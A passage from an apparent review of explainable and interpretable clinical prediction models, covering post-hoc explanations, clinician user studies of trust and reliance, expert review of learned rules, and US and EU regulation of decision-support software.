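Post-hoc explanations can help with debugging even if some of them are wrong. A developer who sees a patient ID number near the top of a list of important variables can remove it, retrain the model and measure the effect. A doctor can't test an explanation this way, which may be why even the critics accept explanations as a research tool.

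In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that post-hoc explanations also have a role at the bedside. They answer Ghassemi and colleagues by distinguishing images from health records. A highlighted patch of a scan may contain a kidney, but the highlighting doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the patch. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it makes sense.

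This reply is only partly convincing. Property tax also has a clear meaning, but that didn't make its contribution of 448 correct. A familiar variable may even make an unfaithful explanation more believable. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations did not help 457 clinicians recognise biased predictions.

Cinà and colleagues argue more convincingly that medicine doesn't have to choose between validation and explanation. A hospital can demand both, and developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. They compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, which researchers often misunderstand but haven't abandoned. They propose training as the remedy, which can correct a misreading but can't help a doctor spot an unfaithful explanation that looks plausible.

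Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would change the result. Counterfactuals work well for helping patients contest a decision. If a patient learns that a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 12 would have given a low predicted risk, someone can check for a misplaced decimal point. Counterfactuals work less well in medicine for showing patients what to change, because the inputs that change a prediction may not be the ones that change the patient's health.

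In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue that doctors need causal detail to justify treatment, while patients need an account in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes. None of the four methods identifies causes, so a doctor would have to add them from medical knowledge and make clear that they didn't come from the model.

### The comparison with drugs

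A common reply to demands for explanation is that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Babic and colleagues note that doctors also often don't know the details of a drug's trials, and reasonably trust the regulator and other experts. Mattioli and Pelillo describe a similar argument by Alex London, who puts accuracy before explanation because much of medicine rests on tested associations instead of established causes.

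The comparison with drugs shows that understanding isn't always necessary. But that argument relies on clinical trials, and Babic and colleagues report that most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that usually doesn't require a trial. A prediction model can also stop working for reasons that don't affect a pill. For example, the Leiden rule that counts potassium tests could fail in a hospital with different testing habits. A doctor there could see the problem by reading the rule, but with a black box the problem would only show up after the model made errors.

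Cinà and colleagues instead draw a comparison with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the operator has to recognise when something has gone wrong. They add that an unknown mechanism is a gap in knowledge that medicine should try to fill, and that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary practice. These are good reasons to prefer a readable model when one performs equally well. They don't support adding an unreliable explanation to a black box, because the explanation could mislead the operator.

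Philosophers who reject London's view disagree about what should replace it. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog thinks trust also requires justification and accountability, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations tied to causal hypotheses that researchers can test. A readable risk model could meet Herzog's standard but would usually fail Boge and Mosig's, because its rules describe associations. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explaining black boxes, relying on their proven reliability, and making models interpretable by design. Grote considers interpretable design the most promising way to ensure that models work in new settings and help doctors make better decisions.

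### Misreading a readable model

Babic and colleagues point out that people can misunderstand even a regression. The developers of the sepsis rules seem to have misread their own condition on bilirubin. With an interpretable model, the rules readers see are the ones that produce the prediction, but readers may still draw the wrong medical conclusions from them.

The two kinds of mistake differ in how easily someone else can correct them. Anyone with the sepsis rules can remove the bilirubin condition and see how little it matters. If a SHAP chart overstated bilirubin's importance, a doctor could not tell from the chart alone. Checking it would require access to the black box, a suitable set of patient records and someone able to repeat the calculation.

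## What clinicians do with rules, importance scores and explanations

Researchers can study whether explanations improve medical decisions by showing clinicians predictions with and without explanations. Most studies measure whether clinicians like, understand or trust an explanation. Fewer test whether explanations help them reject bad advice, and those that do have mostly found little or no benefit.

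### Trust, agreement, accuracy and reliance

These studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings of statements such as "I am confident in the system" |
| Agreement with the model | How often a clinician's answer matches the model's, or how far it moves towards it |
| Accuracy of the final decision | The share of decisions that match what happened to the patient or an expert diagnosis |
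| Appropriate reliance | How often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice, counted separately |

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a risk, researchers often measure agreement by the weight of advice:

$$\frac{\text{final answer} - \text{initial answer}}{\text{model's advice} - \text{initial answer}}$$

A doctor who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees that the model predicts 40%, and settles on 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

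Agreement can rise without any improvement in decisions. Here is an invented example in which a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is wrong about 20 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 86% | 94% |
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 78% |

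The separate counts show that the doctors have become worse at catching the model's mistakes. Measuring only agreement would make these explanations look like a success, and measuring only accuracy would show no effect.

How much clinicians say they trust a model is also a poor measure of how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, a correlation of about 0.5. Dermatologists with very high or very low trust tended to rely on the model too much or too little.

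### Three explanations of the same alarm

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The network was trained on 284,302 hospital admissions in Chicago. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems.

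Each participant reviewed five realistic, partly altered patient cases:

1. They read a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five that best showed the patient was in danger.
2. They saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order.
3. After each explanation, they could change their ranking, and they rated statements about trust and understanding from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

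One explanation gave each measurement's contribution to the prediction, much as SHAP does. Another was a counterfactual, and the third was an anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the model's classification.

| Average response | Contributions | Counterfactual | Anchor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
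| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.) Contributions ranked first on every measure, and their lead was statistically significant after adjustment for the case, the order and the participant's background. But a trust score of 0.54 is only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", and the explanations' scores differ by roughly a fifth of a step on the scale. When participants gave each type an overall rating at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

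The written comments showed a clearer preference for contributions. Of the 24 comments on contributions, 15 were positive, whereas 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals and 12 of the 25 on rules were negative.

The content of the rules may be part of the reason, because the conditions that determine a classification may not be the facts that worry a clinician most. In one example, the conditions were a lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21%, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition only means the patient was getting extra oxygen. None of these values is very alarming, and a nurse could reasonably wonder why a patient who meets these conditions is among the 5% at highest risk.

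Presentation may also have mattered, because participants saw contributions as charts of five to seven measurements over time and rules as text with two to six conditions. When asked about the rules, 32 of 38 participants preferred a few key conditions to the complete list. But an anchor may no longer guarantee the classification if some of its conditions are removed.

Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 to 1.89 after they used them, while nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations help physicians reason about a diagnosis, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. Nearly half the participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

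The study's main limitation is that the model labelled all five patients high-risk, and a physician on the research team had checked that they looked high-risk. A participant who accepted every prediction would therefore have done no worse than one who checked each one. The results support showing contributions if the aim is to give clinicians an explanation they like, but the study can't show which explanation leads to better decisions.

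### What heart specialists made of SHAP and anchors

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found similar preferences in interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each considered the same patient, for whom a random forest had estimated the risk of worsening heart failure using seven blood measurements. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked anchors last. Ten people criticised the anchor for lacking clinical relevance, often because it seemed to state the obvious.

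The SHAP chart was popular partly because it matched what participants already believed. Ten of them said it agreed with their own reasoning, and one said they would have guessed the top-ranked blood test, NT-proBNP. This agreement is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because a model can weigh NT-proBNP heavily and still be wrong about a patient.

Participants also didn't always immediately understand the explanations they liked. Seven were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value is, until an interviewer explained it. Some read the separate counterfactual scenarios as steps to take one after another. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, a study of a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, likewise concluded that clinicians needed a spoken explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

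One cardiologist in the German study said of the SHAP chart, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". That treats a SHAP value as if it showed a cause. The same cardiologist also suggested using the chart as a reason to investigate possible anaemia, which is much safer.

### Charts, clinical language and conversation

Raw SHAP charts can be translated into clinical language if clinicians find them confusing. Barbu and colleagues describe a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians deciding on blood products for patients before surgery. Clinician-friendly explanations scored higher than raw SHAP plots for acceptance, trust and usability.

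This is a good reason not to show surgeons a SHAP plot without an explanation. Whether the explanation makes surgery safer depends on which advice it made surgeons more willing to accept. Clear language makes a SHAP value easier to understand, but not more faithful to the model.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effects of format and content in experiments with the general public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted a simpler method, Occlusion-1, more than SHAP, but most of that advantage seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. In Brown and colleagues' study, the charts did better than the text, so neither format is always better. When a study presents two explanation methods in different formats, it can easily mistake an effect of format for a difference between the methods.

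According to DHInsights, a health technology news site, explanations written by a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. That could be useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for another test.

Barbu and colleagues tested a chat assistant against a dashboard of charts and sliders. Both explained the same heart disease model with SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if questions. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers rejected five submissions that showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. The remaining five participants are enough to identify problems but too few to estimate how common they are.

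When asked which variable contributed most to one patient's prediction, all five participants using the dashboard named the most important variable for the model as a whole. The dashboard displayed both rankings side by side, and participants confused a variable's importance across all patients with its contribution to one prediction. In the chat, four of five correctly named the top variable for the patient they were asked about.

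The chat caused a different confusion, as one participant thought that the language model answering the questions had also made the heart disease prediction. On a five-point scale, participants typically rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but its median trust rating was no higher. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted the chat and the dashboard combined.

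The heart disease model was a decision tree at most four levels deep, so participants could have read its rules directly, but they received post-hoc explanations instead.

### More confidence without clearly better decisions

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions. Their system, AICare, shows a patient's predicted risk over time, the importance of each variable, and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China, including nurses and trainees, judged either the risk of death in kidney patients or the risk of premature birth. Each judged five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same records, in an order that varied between participants.

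With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, and both differences were statistically significant. The average time per case hardly changed, at 118 seconds with the system and 113 without.

Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, all at one kidney unit:

| Clinicians | Correct with AICare | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior | 80% | 56% |
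| Three junior | 60% | 73% |
| All eight | 72.5% | 62.5% |

None of these differences is significant. With five cases per person in each condition, clinicians overall gave four more correct answers out of 40, and the juniors gave two fewer out of 15. The juniors' result would be worrying if it held up in a larger study, because junior clinicians are most likely to need help.

Screen recordings suggest a reason for the pattern. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors and switched between past and current data more often. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the model's logic and the juniors as using its output to organise their thinking. But only three juniors had usable recordings, so this explanation is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

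The comparison also can't isolate the effect of explanations. The control condition had no predictions, so AICare's effects could come from the risk estimates, the explanations or better charts. To test explanations alone, researchers need a group that gets the predictions without explanations.

### When the advice is wrong

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians received AI advice, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had supposedly used.

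Without any advice, clinicians were 73% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Source of advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points, which was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They should have helped to expose the bias, because they could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice harms diagnosis and that heatmaps don't prevent most of the harm, but it doesn't show that they made the harm worse.

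The result may not apply to explanations of blood tests and vital signs, which Cinà and colleagues consider easier for doctors to judge. In a 2023 study using that kind of data, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two treatments for a series of patients. Sometimes the doctors first saw an AI recommendation, with or without a simple list of important variables. The recommendation clearly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation didn't increase that influence. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to be influenced by them, which is a direct reason to doubt studies that rely on such ratings.

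In a follow-up, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked as they considered safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't pay noticeably more attention to the explanations in those cases. The time they spent looking at the explanations also didn't match how useful they said the explanations were.

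Other experiments have found that explanations do change behaviour. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation. More influence helps only when the advice is good. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate than those using an unexplained model, but overruled the model's wrong outputs less often. Both can happen if the model is usually right, because the accuracy gained by following more correct advice outweighs the accuracy lost by following more mistakes.

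Simple explanations can carry the same risk. In an experiment published by Jacobs and colleagues in 2021, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they saw wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations than when they had no advice. Brown and colleagues cite this study and Jabbour's to warn that explanations can accompany worse decisions if the prediction is wrong.

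An average can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them, and the researchers couldn't find a characteristic that predicted who would benefit.

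These experiments give stronger evidence that explanations fail to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that explanations make clinicians believe it. Still, some studies found enough harm to justify testing for it before a hospital adds explanations to an alarm. The hospital could include known errors in a training exercise and count how many of them staff catch with and without the explanations.

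### Readable models compared with explained black boxes

None of these experiments tests Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with interpretable models. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to either an interpretable model or an equally accurate black box with explanations, and include patients for whom each model was wrong. For example, one group could use the five readmission rules from Leiden while the other used boosted trees with SHAP values. Such studies seem scarce. Most research on how clinicians respond to "rules", including the work of Brown and Haas, uses anchors or other rules extracted from a black box.

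The closest comparison is *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), in which ten clinicians reviewed predictions of whether covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They saw a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links variables by probabilities, and two post-hoc methods, SHAP and AraucanaXAI. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision tree to a black box's predictions for cases similar to one patient. The clinicians preferred SHAP, mainly because it seemed simpler.

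That result counts against the idea that doctors will naturally prefer an interpretable model, but a network of probabilities is harder to read than a points table or five rules. It also provides little evidence about how much clinicians rely on a model. In a thesis on the same comparison, Orlowska reports that clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. If both figures describe the same set of responses, the clinicians accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, because even if they accepted every correct one, the other 36 percentage points must have come from the half that were wrong.

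In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) tested a mixture of the two approaches with 14 healthcare professionals in Bangladesh, all with less than five years of experience. The researchers wrote 12 pregnancy risk rules based on obstetric guidelines, calculated a score from them, and gave that score to a boosted tree model as one of eight inputs. Participants saw three cases and chose between rules with SHAP, SHAP alone, and a risk score with no explanation.

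Clinicians preferred the combination in 30 of 42 responses, although its share fell from 79% in the low-risk and medium-risk cases to 57% in the high-risk one. In 55% of responses, they said they would trust the explanations in practice, but the average clarity rating was only about 3 out of 5. The combination also included more clinical information than the alternatives, so its popularity may not be due to the rules.

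The rules were readable but didn't produce the final prediction, so a doctor who checked all 12 still wouldn't know how the boosted trees had used the score. Participants' trust in the model was also a poor measure of its quality. The variable with the highest SHAP importance was access to healthcare, a synthetic regional score that the researchers had added to the patient records. Participants did notice that the model lacked important information, such as the stage of pregnancy and complications in earlier pregnancies.

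The best evidence on whether readable models help people catch errors comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices. Everyone got advice from a linear regression with two or eight variables. Some participants could see its coefficients, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

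People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were better at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely in general, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information distracted people from the strange combination of rooms.

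This challenges the case for readable models, because someone reading a points table can correct for a misleading item only after noticing it. Doctors may notice more, since they know far more about patients than most people know about New York apartments. But they are also busier, and printing the rules may not be enough to make them look for exceptions.

### How rarely developers ask clinicians

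Most published explanations are never tested by clinicians. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease. Almost half didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. Most of the rest compared the explanations with the medical literature, which can show that a highlighted variable is plausible but not that a doctor would use it well.

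*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies and found that only 16 reported using a specific explanation method. It calls for explanations that clinicians have validated, and notes that SHAP and LIME don't by themselves show that an explanation is stable or useful.

When developers do ask clinicians, the test is often small. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5. The paper cautions that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. The same ratings from many more clinicians still couldn't show whether the explanations would help them recognise a wrong prediction.

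## Expert review and regulation of readable models

Most of these experiments asked clinicians to judge one prediction at a time. A readable model also allows a slower review before any patient depends on it. Experts can read its rules, question any that look wrong and trace them back to the data. Developers can then remove or change a rule and test the result.

### The rule that made asthma look protective

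The best-known example comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). The project trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

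In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* that a hospital that based treatment on the predicted risk would treat patients with asthma less aggressively and harm them.

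The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared it contained similar errors that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

Today, a partial dependence plot could expose the asthma effect in a neural network, but only if someone thought to plot asthma and noticed that the effect was in the wrong direction. Many importance scores would show only that asthma affected the predictions. A doctor who reads a list of rules can find the fault without suspecting it first, if the list is short enough to read.

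### Why deleting the rule does not repair the data

In a hypothetical example, 12% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. All patients with asthma get intensive care and 6% of them die, but 20% would die with ordinary care. A model trained on these patients' records predicts a 6% risk of death for a patient with asthma. If the developers delete the asthma rule and change nothing else, the prediction rises to about 12%. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs the 20% figure, but it can't be estimated from the records because no patient with asthma received ordinary care.

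Refitting the model after the deletion may bring the error back. If the records also list inhaler prescriptions, the lasso can give inhalers most of the weight that asthma had. To prevent this, the developers would have to find and remove every variable that stands in for asthma.

The edited model will also tend to look worse in testing. Test patients from the same hospital received the same treatment, so a model that predicts 6% for those with asthma scores better than one that predicts 12%. Correcting the model properly requires other evidence, such as records from patients with asthma who had ordinary care, or a risk estimate from earlier studies. Without such evidence, it may be safest not to use the model for patients with asthma.

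### Asking clinicians to rate the rules

Reviewers can easily overlook a strange rule in a long list. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned the review into a systematic procedure. They used 24,508 intensive care cases from MIMIC-II, the earlier version of the Boston database, and 17 variables to predict death in hospital. The method works as follows:

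1. Fit RuleFit and keep the rules with nonzero weights. This produced 126 rules, each with three to five variables.
2. Show clinicians the patients each rule describes, giving the typical value and range of each variable beside those for all patients.
3. Ask the clinicians to rate these patients' risk of death relative to all patients, from 1 (much lower) to 5 (much higher), without showing them how many died.
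4. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating, and again by the actual death rate.
5. Subtract one rank from the other, and investigate the rules with the largest gaps.
6. Refit the model, either dropping those rules or penalising them more heavily.

Fifteen clinicians rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average. Reviewing 24,508 patient records one by one would have been impossible.

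For rule $k$, the gap is

$$\Delta_k = \text{rank by death rate} - \text{rank by clinicians' rating}$$

One version of the penalty in step 6 is

$$\lambda \sum_k \frac{|\Delta_k|}{\text{SD}_k}\,|a_k|$$

where $a_k$ is the rule's weight and $\text{SD}_k$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. If a rule has a gap of 40 places and a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight counts 80 times in the penalty. With a standard deviation of 1, it counts 40 times, because the clinicians were less sure of their answer.

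### What the disagreements revealed

The clinicians' ratings generally rose with the actual death rates, so the large gaps stood out. One rule described patients with a fast heart rate, a very low coma score, fairly good oxygen levels and no sign of kidney failure. The clinicians ranked it 43 places higher for risk than it ranked by actual death rate.

The cause was the way the database coded patients with a breathing tube. Staff couldn't assess their responsiveness, and the database recorded the lowest possible coma score for them. Gennatas and colleagues checked this in a later version of the database. Among patients with a coma score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube. The low score therefore mixed deeply unconscious patients with others who might have been only sedated.

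A second fault involved the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen they breathe in. A high ratio is a good sign, but patients who met some rules requiring a high ratio died more often than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the usual method of filling gaps with the average had given them all a value of 332.6. Rules that required a ratio above about 337 therefore excluded these patients, most of whom had no breathing tube. About 60% of the remaining patients had one, and 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

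The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both in a random forest and in the clinicians' answers, but for different reasons. The clinicians used it to judge how well the lungs worked, while in the forest it served as a proxy for breathing tubes, which the data set didn't record. An analyst who compared only the two importance rankings would have missed this difference and found the agreement reassuring.

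The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, which other studies have linked to death, and overestimated the risk for people over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate a rule, but it does not show whether the clinicians were right. The automatic penalty weakens a sound rule about urea as readily as a faulty one about coma scores, so investigating each gap seems safer than relying on step 6 alone.

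### Whether expert review improves accuracy

Dropping the disputed rules made the model less accurate on held-out MIMIC-II patients, whose records contained the same faults as the training data. It made the model more accurate on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some variables, and on patients from the following four years. However, accuracy fell when only the 53 least disputed rules remained.

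The model also needed fewer training patients when it used only the rules that clinicians mostly agreed with. Its accuracy on the recoded records levelled off at about 400 patients, compared with 800 when it used all the rules. But these figures count only the patients used to fit the weights, since RuleFit had already found the rules in a much larger set. All the patients came from one hospital, so the tests show that the model is robust to changes in coding and over time, but they don't show whether it would work at other hospitals.

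Digitale and colleagues tried the method at a second hospital. They predicted whether children in intensive care would come off a ventilator within the next 12 hours or so and not need the breathing tube reinserted in the following 48 hours. The data covered 1,092 children and 1,436 periods on a ventilator, divided into 56,378 four-hour windows. RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them in a median of 20 minutes.

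| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| All rules kept, disputed ones penalised | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Three most disputed rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Eleven most disputed rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The gain at the other hospital was statistically significant with three rules dropped (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013), but Digitale and colleagues say it is unlikely to matter clinically. They had no separate data for choosing how many rules to drop, so the best result in the table is probably slightly optimistic.

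The clinicians' review may not explain all of the improvement. The original model used the lasso, while the reviewed versions had new weights from ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. The published comparison lacks two fair controls, one that refits the rules with ridge regression but without the clinicians' ratings, and one that drops three rules at random.

The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. Clinicians thought these children had a good chance of coming off it soon, but none in the training data did so 12 hours later. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the 12-hour figure misled the experts. The study's design may also explain the disagreement. It excluded children who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, so almost any child who came off 12 hours later would have been left out of the data.

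Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, used second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou, China, to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used the lasso to cut them to 389. After clinicians reviewed the rules and the researchers retrained the model, 180 remained. The F1 score on test patients rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and then to 0.56, but the last increase combines the effects of review and retraining.

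In the Boston data, the 180 rules caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, with a median warning of 20 minutes. The random forest, with its threshold set to maximise the F1 score, caught 1,109 with a median warning of 40 minutes. Its overall F1 score was still lower than that of the rules (0.48 compared with 0.53). Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious expert rules may explain why the system misses so many events. The rules average nine conditions each, so the bedside display groups them into nine patterns, such as rising heart rate with falling blood pressure.

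Experts can also help write the rules. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, only 1% of the data entries called for an alert, too few to learn reliable rules from. The developers therefore used machine learning to suggest rules that an expert might not think of, and left the design to the expert. They argue that people are poor at formulating precise rules but good at spotting conditions that won't hold elsewhere.

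Software can do part of the checking. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) label each variable by the kind of evidence it provides and reject any rule that uses the wrong kind before the rule reaches a patient. They demonstrated this only on genetic variants. A hospital could apply the same idea to risk models by banning rules that, like one of the Leiden readmission rules, count tests instead of using their results.

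### A learned score in hospital use

The 2HELPS2B score is a very small model learned from data that estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors need long recordings to find them, but equipment and staff are limited.

Aaron Struck and colleagues published the score in 2017, using 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients. An algorithm chose the items and gave them whole-number points. Five items are worth one point each, including a previous seizure and certain repeating patterns in the recording. A sixth, brief bursts of rapid rhythmic activity, is worth two. The predicted risk is 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two and 50% with three. The AUC was about 0.82.

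In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 other patients from six centres to work out how long each patient should be monitored. An hour of recording was enough for patients with no points, while those with one point needed about 12 hours and those with two or more needed at least 24. A neurologist can check every point against the recording. However, the score's reliability depends on how accurately that neurologist reads the EEG, and the study used existing records, so it did not test whether using the score improved patients' health.

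### US rules on decision support software

Neither US nor EU law requires a clinical model to be interpretable. US law focuses mainly on whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, which helps determine whether software counts as a medical device.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance twice in January 2026, the second time to make a minor correction. The final version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the new text keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding law.

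Under that law, software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in a transcript of the document:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

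For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and tell the user about missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary. A black-box model could therefore qualify if its documentation is good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the developers don't adequately disclose its inputs, the details of the training and validation data, or the key variables behind each recommendation. A developer might use SHAP to identify those variables, but the doctor's review would then include any misleading SHAP values.

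A readable model can still be a device. The FDA considers that doctors have too little time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, so a sepsis alarm fails the fourth criterion even if it consists of a single rule. The same reasoning would probably apply to the Mannheim model if a hospital used it to trigger alarms. The Leiden rules support a less urgent decision, but one of them uses the median respiratory rate over a day, which the FDA might regard as a pattern of repeated measurements. A model that counts as a device is still allowed, but its developer must meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA review before sale.

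### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under device law. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and test accuracy. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much and can override it. A points table makes these duties easier to meet, but the Act doesn't prescribe a type of model.

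These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for emergency patient triage, the date is 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role these stand-alone systems play in certain decisions that affect them.

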